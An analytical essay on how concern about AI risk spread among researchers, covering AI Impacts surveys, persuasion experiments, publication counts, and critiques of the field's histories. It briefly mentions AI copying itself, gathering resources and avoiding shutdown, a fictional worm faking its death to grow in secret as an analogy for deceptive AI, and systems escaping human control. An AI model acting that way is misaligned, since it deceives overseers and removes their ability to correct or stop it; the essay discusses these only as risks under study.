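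Late in the autumn, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a scheme requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before a model passed each agreed limit. The proposal did not settle who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wanted to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

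Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model that spends longer working on a problem may become much more capable without getting any better at predicting text. Outsiders also could not check OpenAI's published figures.

Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people could understand. That is a reason to limit capability whether or not any agent has misbehaved. Anthropic likewise said it had delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks to strengthen safety, and had decided to do so independently of any incidents.

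## What surveys and publication counts show

Most AI researchers have not recorded their views as fully as the people in these cases did, but surveys give some idea of what they believe. Many more researchers wanted safety research in 2022 than in 2016, but their estimates of the danger did not rise until later, and then only a little.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading venues. The first two surveys covered NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and the later ones covered six venues. The questions have hardly changed, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The latest survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to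 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | Median estimate of the worst outcomes | Want society to prioritise safety research more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 72% |

The risk column uses answers to two different questions. In 2016 researchers estimated the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". From 2022 they also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table uses this second question for the later years. The median answer to each question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023.

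Support for safety research rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022 while the median risk estimate stayed the same. In 2024 the median doubled, but support rose by only two points.

Support for safety research could rise without the median risk estimate rising, partly because a 5% chance of something like extinction is already a good reason for research. A researcher who believed in that risk in 2016 may have thought nobody could do anything useful about it, then changed their mind after seeing colleagues run experiments on it.

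People may also want safety research for other reasons. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the 2024 results, says that 83% of researchers saw AI helping to spread false information as a substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Since 72% wanted more safety research, at least 26% wanted it without being that worried about badly chosen goals.

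Another possibility is that few individuals changed their minds. AI Impacts surveys whoever has published recently, so each survey reaches a different group, and machine learning attracted many newcomers after 2016. Suppose a third of the 2022 respondents were already in the field in 2016, and 49% of them still wanted more safety research, as in 2016. If 79% of the newcomers wanted it, the overall share would be 69% without anyone having changed their mind.

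The doubling of the median in 2024 is less dramatic than it sounds, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a small shift can move the median from one to the other. For example, if 52 out of 100 researchers say 5% and the other 48 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If three researchers change their answer from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In 2024 the figure was 51% across the versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. The mean estimate moved much less than the median. It was 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and 18.3% in 2024.

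### Earlier dates without more worry

The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the first survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. In later surveys, that year moved to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The median risk estimate stayed at 5% as AI capability grew, and support for safety research rose by one point. The large increase in support had come earlier, when the expected date had hardly moved. These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the capability explanation, because if growing capability had made researchers worry about the outcome, their risk estimates should have risen sharply at the same time. They fit no better with the idea that discouraging findings convinced the profession, because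 the risk estimates should then have risen before 2022.

However, the expected date is an imperfect measure of how urgent the subject felt. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast moved only from 2061 to 2059, but that date went from being 45 years away to 37. Researchers had also watched AI improve a great deal. Whatever they thought about superintelligence, they may have concluded that AI needed more safety work because people were beginning to use it everywhere.

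In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Someone can therefore expect AI to turn out well on balance without assuming that it will do so by itself. In 2024, 34% of the researchers would have been most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, and another 34% if it developed more slowly.

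### How far to trust the answers

Because response rates were low, worried people may have been overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers good evidence that this did not produce the 5% median. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The median was also 5% among researchers who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, a group unlikely to include many activists.

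Women took part in the survey at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues that the survey draws on.

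The question's wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that newspaper headlines in January 2024 announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the question also covered permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the 5% was for extinction.

The answers are also inconsistent. One version of the question asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, yet its median in 2023 was 10%, twice the median for the general question. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply by 2042, but did not expect every *occupation* to be automatable until 2098. These numbers are rough guesses,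 and are better evidence that researchers take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

Surveys that ask other questions can give a different impression. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that a similar question in a survey published in 2022 by Baobao Zhang and colleagues produced a median of 2%. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Only 4% of those contacted for that study replied, but its result is compatible with the others, because someone can think AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation and still worry more about misinformation.

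Survey results also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and both are very far from extinction.

All four AI Impacts surveys came before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Cybernews, a media outlet, polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll can't show that the incident changed opinions, because its question was different from the one AI Impacts asked in 2024, and the margin of error in such a small poll is nearly ten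 points even if the sample was random.

### Who gets the invitation

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, a few years after the 2009 AAAI panel reported its scepticism. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe.

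That average combines groups with very different views. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance at 24%, while a group of the most-cited AI researchers put it at 8%. Because the sample included many conference attendees, the similarity between its overall 18% and the mean of 18.3% in the 2024 AI Impacts survey is weak evidence that the profession's views stayed the same over the twelve years between them.

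In a more extreme example, before a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. That was about three times the researchers' mean estimate in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come, and also mentions AI's progress between the two surveys and small differences in the question.

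Selection can affect forecasts of progress too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. This would tend to make the forecast dates too early, but it wouldn't necessarily make the estimates of danger too low, since researchers who expect rapid progress may also be more worried about its risks.

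### Does learning about safety make people worry?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether sceptics simply hadn't come across the arguments. Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. Many did not know basic terms from the safety literature. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals.

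People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

That may be true, but the link doesn't show it. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Safety researchers also made up 9% of the sample, mostly from one fellowship programme. They know the terms from their work, and many chose that work because they were worried. Even a group this small can create a link when learning the terms has no effect.

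A pattern close to the one Field found can arise even if learning a term changes nobody's opinion. In a hypothetical survey of 10 safety researchers and 90 other experts, all the safety researchers know the term, and none of them thinks people can always switch AI off. Nine of the other experts also know the term, and 40% think AI can always be switched off, both among those nine and among the 81 who don't know the term. About 19% of the 19 people who know the term therefore hold this view (0.4 × 9 = 3.6, and 3.6 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.19), compared with 40% of those who don't.

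The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks was also modest, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The much larger 2023 survey by AI Impacts gives further reason for doubt, because researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher risk estimates than those who had thought about them less.

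Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to test whether arguments cause concern. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random: an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention superhuman AI. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading.

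Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past the reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Five minutes with an article is also a weak test, since Yudkowsky needed years to change his mind and Bengio remained unpersuaded after reading a whole book by Russell.

### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much more time in its 2022 persuasion tournament, which had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, and 80 were experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts.

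Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that, after four months, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. They found that neither group had changed the other's views much.

They also found that these estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate test, they told some respondents about other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". These respondents gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than those who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the risk is tiny but feels obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the median in its own surveys, but it doesn't explain why the lightning example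 had such a large effect.

In the spring of 2023, the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read one another's arguments, discussed them and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates.

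| Group | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (median) | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Concerned (median) | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group lowered its estimate by five points, and the sceptics hardly changed theirs. One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a conclusion would be discouraging about both AI's capabilities and its behaviour. But answering even a question like this would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

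The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics thought AI could be dangerous, but they expected the danger to be distant because powerful AI would develop more slowly, and they expected people to have time to adapt and fix problems as they arose.

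These studies show that argument alone rarely changes the minds of people who already have a firm view, but they are a poor guide to how a newcomer would respond. The participants in the adversarial collaboration took part because they disagreed, and many already knew the main arguments. Anyone those arguments could easily persuade had probably joined the concerned side before the project began.

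### Counting the papers

Publication counts show how much safety research gets done, which opinion surveys can't. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research concerned safety, although the annual number of safety papers had roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. Also in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 others gave a range of 1% to 3% in *Science*. This small share is compatible with surveys in which most researchers wanted society to do more safety research, because a researcher can support the work without wanting to do it herself.

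The percentage depends heavily on what counts as safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases for AI papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", along with terms for stages of a system's life such as design and training. They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following references from 11 influential ones. After they removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to a narrow field, 383 remained, about a seventh of the total.

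The largest group of papers that passed this test dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train an image classifier when some of the labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes work on corrigibility. Most of the papers were not about losing control of a superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think this is a reason to define safety broadly, since these papers continue a long tradition of making aircraft, medicines and software safe.

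Their definition works for describing the field, but it is less useful for finding out who stopped assuming that AI would turn out well. An engineer can make a classifier more robust without any opinion about advanced AI, so a count can include many researchers who never changed their minds. Their search also excluded most preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much of the writing about loss of control appears, so the count can miss many people who did change their minds.

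The number of papers in their sample grew faster and faster after 2016, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. But a new method creates engineering problems even for people who are sure they can solve them, so this growth could have happened even if researchers had not become less optimistic.

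## Who has written the history, and from what records

People who worry about advanced AI have written most of the history of how that worry spread. Luke Muehlhauser compiled his 2012 timeline of early warnings while running the Singularity Institute. John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, who wrote a 2023 chapter on the field's history, had all worked at Cambridge research centres that study such risks. Tom Adamczewski wrote his 2019 essay at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded in Oxford. These writers know the arguments well, but they tend to attribute changes of mind to the arguments that preceded them. Critics outside the field have paid more attention to money, recruitment and ideology.

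### One timeline and its copies

For *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser looked through fiction and science up to 1993 for the first appearance of each new idea about AI as a possible catastrophe. He concluded that the ideas developed over decades as people passed them on, rather than appearing "all at once in the minds of a Few Great Men". He hoped this would, among other things, discourage hero worship.

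The timeline supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show who believed the ideas. One entry is a 1977 novel in which a computer worm fakes its own death so it can grow in secret. The plot anticipates a modern worry about deceptive AI, but the entry gives no sign that anyone changed their research after reading the novel. The timeline also omits Wiener's 1960 article, the most carefully argued of the early warnings.

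A reader complained that Muehlhauser had left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser replied that his timeline ended in 1993, and asked for any criticism of these ideas from before then. A good candidate would have been the reply to Wiener that Arthur Samuel, an expert on machine learning, published in *Science* within months of Wiener's warning. Someone who read only the timeline might think nobody had answered the early warnings.

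Later accounts copied from Muehlhauser's. In a wiki history, pedrochaves summarises Muehlhauser's series but claims that nobody stated the danger explicitly until Good did in 1970, although Muehlhauser's own timeline quotes Good from 1959 on the possible extermination of the human race. The wiki also swaps the dates of two works by Vernor Vinge. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, by the independent writers Issa Rice and Vipul Naik, repeats several of Muehlhauser's entries, some almost word for word. It gives "Cecil Maxwell", without his surname, Cade, as the source of the 1966 prediction that nations would race to build superior machines. These errors are small, but because the later accounts draw on Muehlhauser's, agreement among all three about the 1960s may be only one piece of evidence.

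Rice and Naik also added a good deal. They record grants as well as ideas, and they include people who had little to do with the institutes, such as the legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed the danger at some length in a 2004 book. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later judged that he had apparently worked independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though he worried more about machines that become self-aware and refuse to take orders. Someone who reaches a similar conclusion independently is better evidence that the arguments are persuasive than one more person persuaded on the same mailing list.

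### Where a period begins

Burden et al. divide the history into three periods: speculation up to 2000, mathematical arguments about rational agents up to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and increasingly experimental work after that. Timelines has five periods: fiction until 1950, scientific speculation from 1950 to 2000, the first safety organisations from 2000 to 2012, a move into the mainstream from 2012 to 2022, and the public excitement that followed ChatGPT.

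The dates chosen for the period partly determine what seems to have caused the change. If it begins just after *Superintelligence*, the book and deep learning stand out. Starting in 2013 draws attention to the Singularity Institute's new name, the sale of its annual conference, and the field's separation from transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans with technology. On that account, AI safety became respectable partly because its advocates changed how they presented themselves, which did not depend on new findings or better machines.

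Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, asked whether people's reasons for worrying about AI had changed. *Superintelligence* had assumed that AI would probably become much more capable in a sudden jump, which would let one system get far enough ahead to take over and leave developers no time to learn by trial and error. By 2019, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace were arguing that misaligned AI could gradually push human values aside without any jump. Other people feared misuse, wars between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one.

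If people keep a conclusion after dropping the argument for it, the argument may not have been what persuaded them. Readers of the essay offered other explanations. One suggested that the field's boundaries had moved, so that people who had always feared misuse now counted as members. Another pointed out that many people took a sudden jump seriously without thinking it likely. Suppose a researcher thinks the jump has a 20% chance of happening and a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 10%. If she later lowers the chance of a jump to 10%, the risk falls to 5%, which is still a good reason to work on it.

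Richard Ngo considered a similar shift in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* and acknowledged that it might be only a change of emphasis. Adamczewski accepted that it was often unclear which argument motivated which person, so his essay is better evidence of what people wrote than of why they believed it.

### Three popular books

The science journalist Tom Chivers wrote *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) about the internet community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and he treats its fears about AI with some sympathy. He shows how people came across the arguments for those fears among friends, which readers couldn't learn from a list of publications.

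Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) draws on interviews with machine-learning researchers. He treats biased software and misbehaving game-playing programs as cases of machines learning something other than what people meant to teach them. This suggests that people could also come to safety research through everyday software failures, a route that hardly appears in histories that begin with superintelligence.

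Karen Hao, a journalist who reported from inside OpenAI in 2019, is much more hostile. In *Empire of AI* (2025), she compares AI companies, which take other people's data and labour, to colonial empires, and argues that OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity helped justify its pursuit of power. If she is right, a company's stated concerns are poor evidence of what its leaders believe, and historians should rely more on what the company did.

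### Recruitment and money

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates on web forums. She ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety research in her spare time.

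This student may never have held an optimistic view that a discouraging finding could change. She looked for like-minded people, found them, and adopted their concerns. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed, who recalled meeting people in clothes advertising effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason. They told her they didn't agree with all its ideas but really liked the community. This is only an anecdote, but the insiders' timelines leave out motives like this.

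Ahmed and her co-authors also point to the Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to such causes in 2022. In the interview, Ahmed said some professors used its grants to buy themselves out of teaching, without asking about the ideas behind the money.

Rice and Naik's Timelines gives further evidence that money mattered. It reports that high cryptocurrency prices led to several donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017. It also reports that Jaan Tallinn's grants, many of them for AI safety, rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, mostly because Ethereum's price had risen and he had made a pledge the year before. Discouraging findings and advances in AI don't explain the timing of this money.

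But money explains how many people worked on safety better than it explains why anyone first thought the work worth funding. Tallinn was already raising money for the Singularity Institute in 2010. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund closed, yet Ahmed found the community larger than ever in 2024. ChatGPT, released the same month as the bankruptcy, probably contributed more to that growth than the grants had.

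The paper deliberately leaves out neighbouring communities, so it can't show that AI safety recruits people differently from other fields. Ozy Brennan made a similar point against other critics in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replying that all social movements raise funds and try to persuade influential people.

### The TESCREAL argument

Brennan was answering Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements aim to transform humanity through technology, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

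*The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises a 2024 paper she co-wrote. The paper argues that the values behind much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that the language of safety helps the people building AGI avoid accountability.

Their account helps explain why people who thought AI might kill everyone founded companies to build it. In the interview with Hendrix, Torres said that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg started DeepMind because they expected superintelligence to be the pivotal event in human history, leading either to utopia or, by default, to destruction. On this view, optimists and alarmists share the belief that superintelligence will decide the future. Yudkowsky fits this description well, since he never doubted that belief and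 changed his mind only about what superintelligence would do.

The TESCREAL account fits other cases badly. Torres's *TESCREAL* dates the movement to the early 1990s, decades after Wiener and Good gave their warnings. Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed in 2023 because language models had improved, and neither had to join a movement first. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on eugenics in the twenty-first century, which may have made eugenics look more important than the rest of the movements' ancestry.

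Brennan accepts that the people grouped under the label have something real in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths, but both expect AI to have a large influence on the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

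Brennan adds that the disagreement over priorities is really about facts, since someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. That is a good reply to anyone who uses the history to dismiss the danger, because a belief can have disreputable origins and still be true. It is a weaker reply to the historical claim, because people's philosophy may affect which arguments they read and whether they find a 30-year forecast believable.

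The critics have some of the weaknesses they find in others. The papers by Ahmed and by Gebru and Torres appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Its editors said that earlier reviewers had resisted criticism of the AI community. That may be true, but sympathetic colleagues are less likely to find mistakes. Torres spent ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, and so is another convert describing a movement they have rejected.

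### When did the Singularity Institute change course?

The Singularity Institute first tried to build a superintelligence and later switched to studying how to make one safe. Burden et al. say it is unclear exactly when this happened. There are at least four candidate dates, depending on what counts as the switch.

| Date | What happened | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* | When did safety become a central part of the design? |
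| 2002 to 2003 | Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to build an AI, and the institute cancelled its programming language | When did its main researcher stop trying to build one quickly? |
| 2005 | The institute moved to California and gave talks on AI and existential risk | When did it take the danger to a wider audience? |
| 2007 | It rewrote the purpose stated in its tax filings | When did its official description change? |

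The attempt to build a superintelligence didn't end with the publication of *Creating Friendly AI*, because the institute launched its programming language for that purpose a month later. The 2002 date comes from Yudkowsky's memoir and refers only to his own decision.

Wikipedia's article on the institute dates the new focus on risk to 2005 and connects it with the move to Silicon Valley. Timelines lends this some support, since it records a presentation at Stanford that year and chapters Yudkowsky wrote for a book on global catastrophes. But he had published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004, so safety research was under way before the move.

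The case for 2007 is the weakest. The institute's stated purpose before then was already to create a "Friendly" AI, so safety was not a new idea. The 2007 text still began with "To develop" and added support for a community of researchers working on artificial general intelligence. That year the institute also appointed Ben Goertzel, who still wanted to build a general AI.

The wording changed more in 2010, when the institute's aim became to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and to improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology. In 2013 it announced that it would focus on mathematical research into Friendly AI. Its official purpose still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals "as necessary".

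The choice of date affects which causes are possible. Growing AI capability is a poor explanation for a change in 2002, before the rapid progress of neural networks. A change in 2013 came just after that progress began, and also after Holden Karnofsky publicly criticized the institute, so either might have contributed. I would use 2002 for a history of attitudes, because Yudkowsky did most to set the institute's direction and he stopped believing that year that he could safely build what it had promised. The later date is better for a history of how the institute spent its time.

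### Gaps in the record

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities. Historians therefore depend heavily on mailing lists, blogs and personal websites. These are often more candid than journal articles, but their authors can alter or delete them, and nobody is obliged to preserve them.

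The Extropians mailing list, where Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel discussed many of their early ideas, began in 1991. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser wrote that its members had agreed to keep everything from before 1998 private. A reader then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive Muehlhauser had copied, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. That archive is still missing about the first five years of posts. An idea that seems to appear first in 1996 may therefore be several years older and may have come from someone else.

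Web pages can be revised after they are published. Timelines records that in September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete, eight months after publishing it. He did so openly, but anyone quoting the page has to separate the original plan from his later comments. The Internet Archive, which saves old copies of websites, has no copy of the institute's site from before 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the institute was founded.

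Outdated web pages can also mislead. While the organisation was still called the Singularity Institute, a reader complained about a promise on its website to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity. The institute replied that the page no longer reflected its position. Sources also differ on when the institute changed its name. Burden et al. give 2012, while Timelines lists an announcement on 30 January 2013.

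Memoirs fill some of these gaps, but they are written with hindsight. Yudkowsky wrote about his mistakes six years after he recognised them, and Karnofsky explained his change of mind in 2016, after he had made AI a priority. Historians can check both accounts against what each man wrote earlier, but many people who changed their minds in private conversations left no such writings.

People who did not change their minds are even harder to find. Suppose 100 researchers read a warning about AI, and it persuades ten of them. Eight of those ten later write about it, because it altered their careers, but only two of the other 90 explain why they were not convinced. A historian relying on these ten accounts would conclude that the warning persuaded 80% of its readers, when it persuaded 10%.

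Selection methods can make this worse. For the years after 2000, Rice and Naik chose commentary that was relatively notable or had changed the conversation in particular communities. This sensibly keeps a timeline short, but it leaves out most of the arguments that nobody took up. The record of the 2009 panel is uneven in the same way. Some members signed the 2015 letter and Andrew Ng publicly dismissed the worry, but a member who read the same arguments and carried on as before without comment left nothing for a historian to cite.
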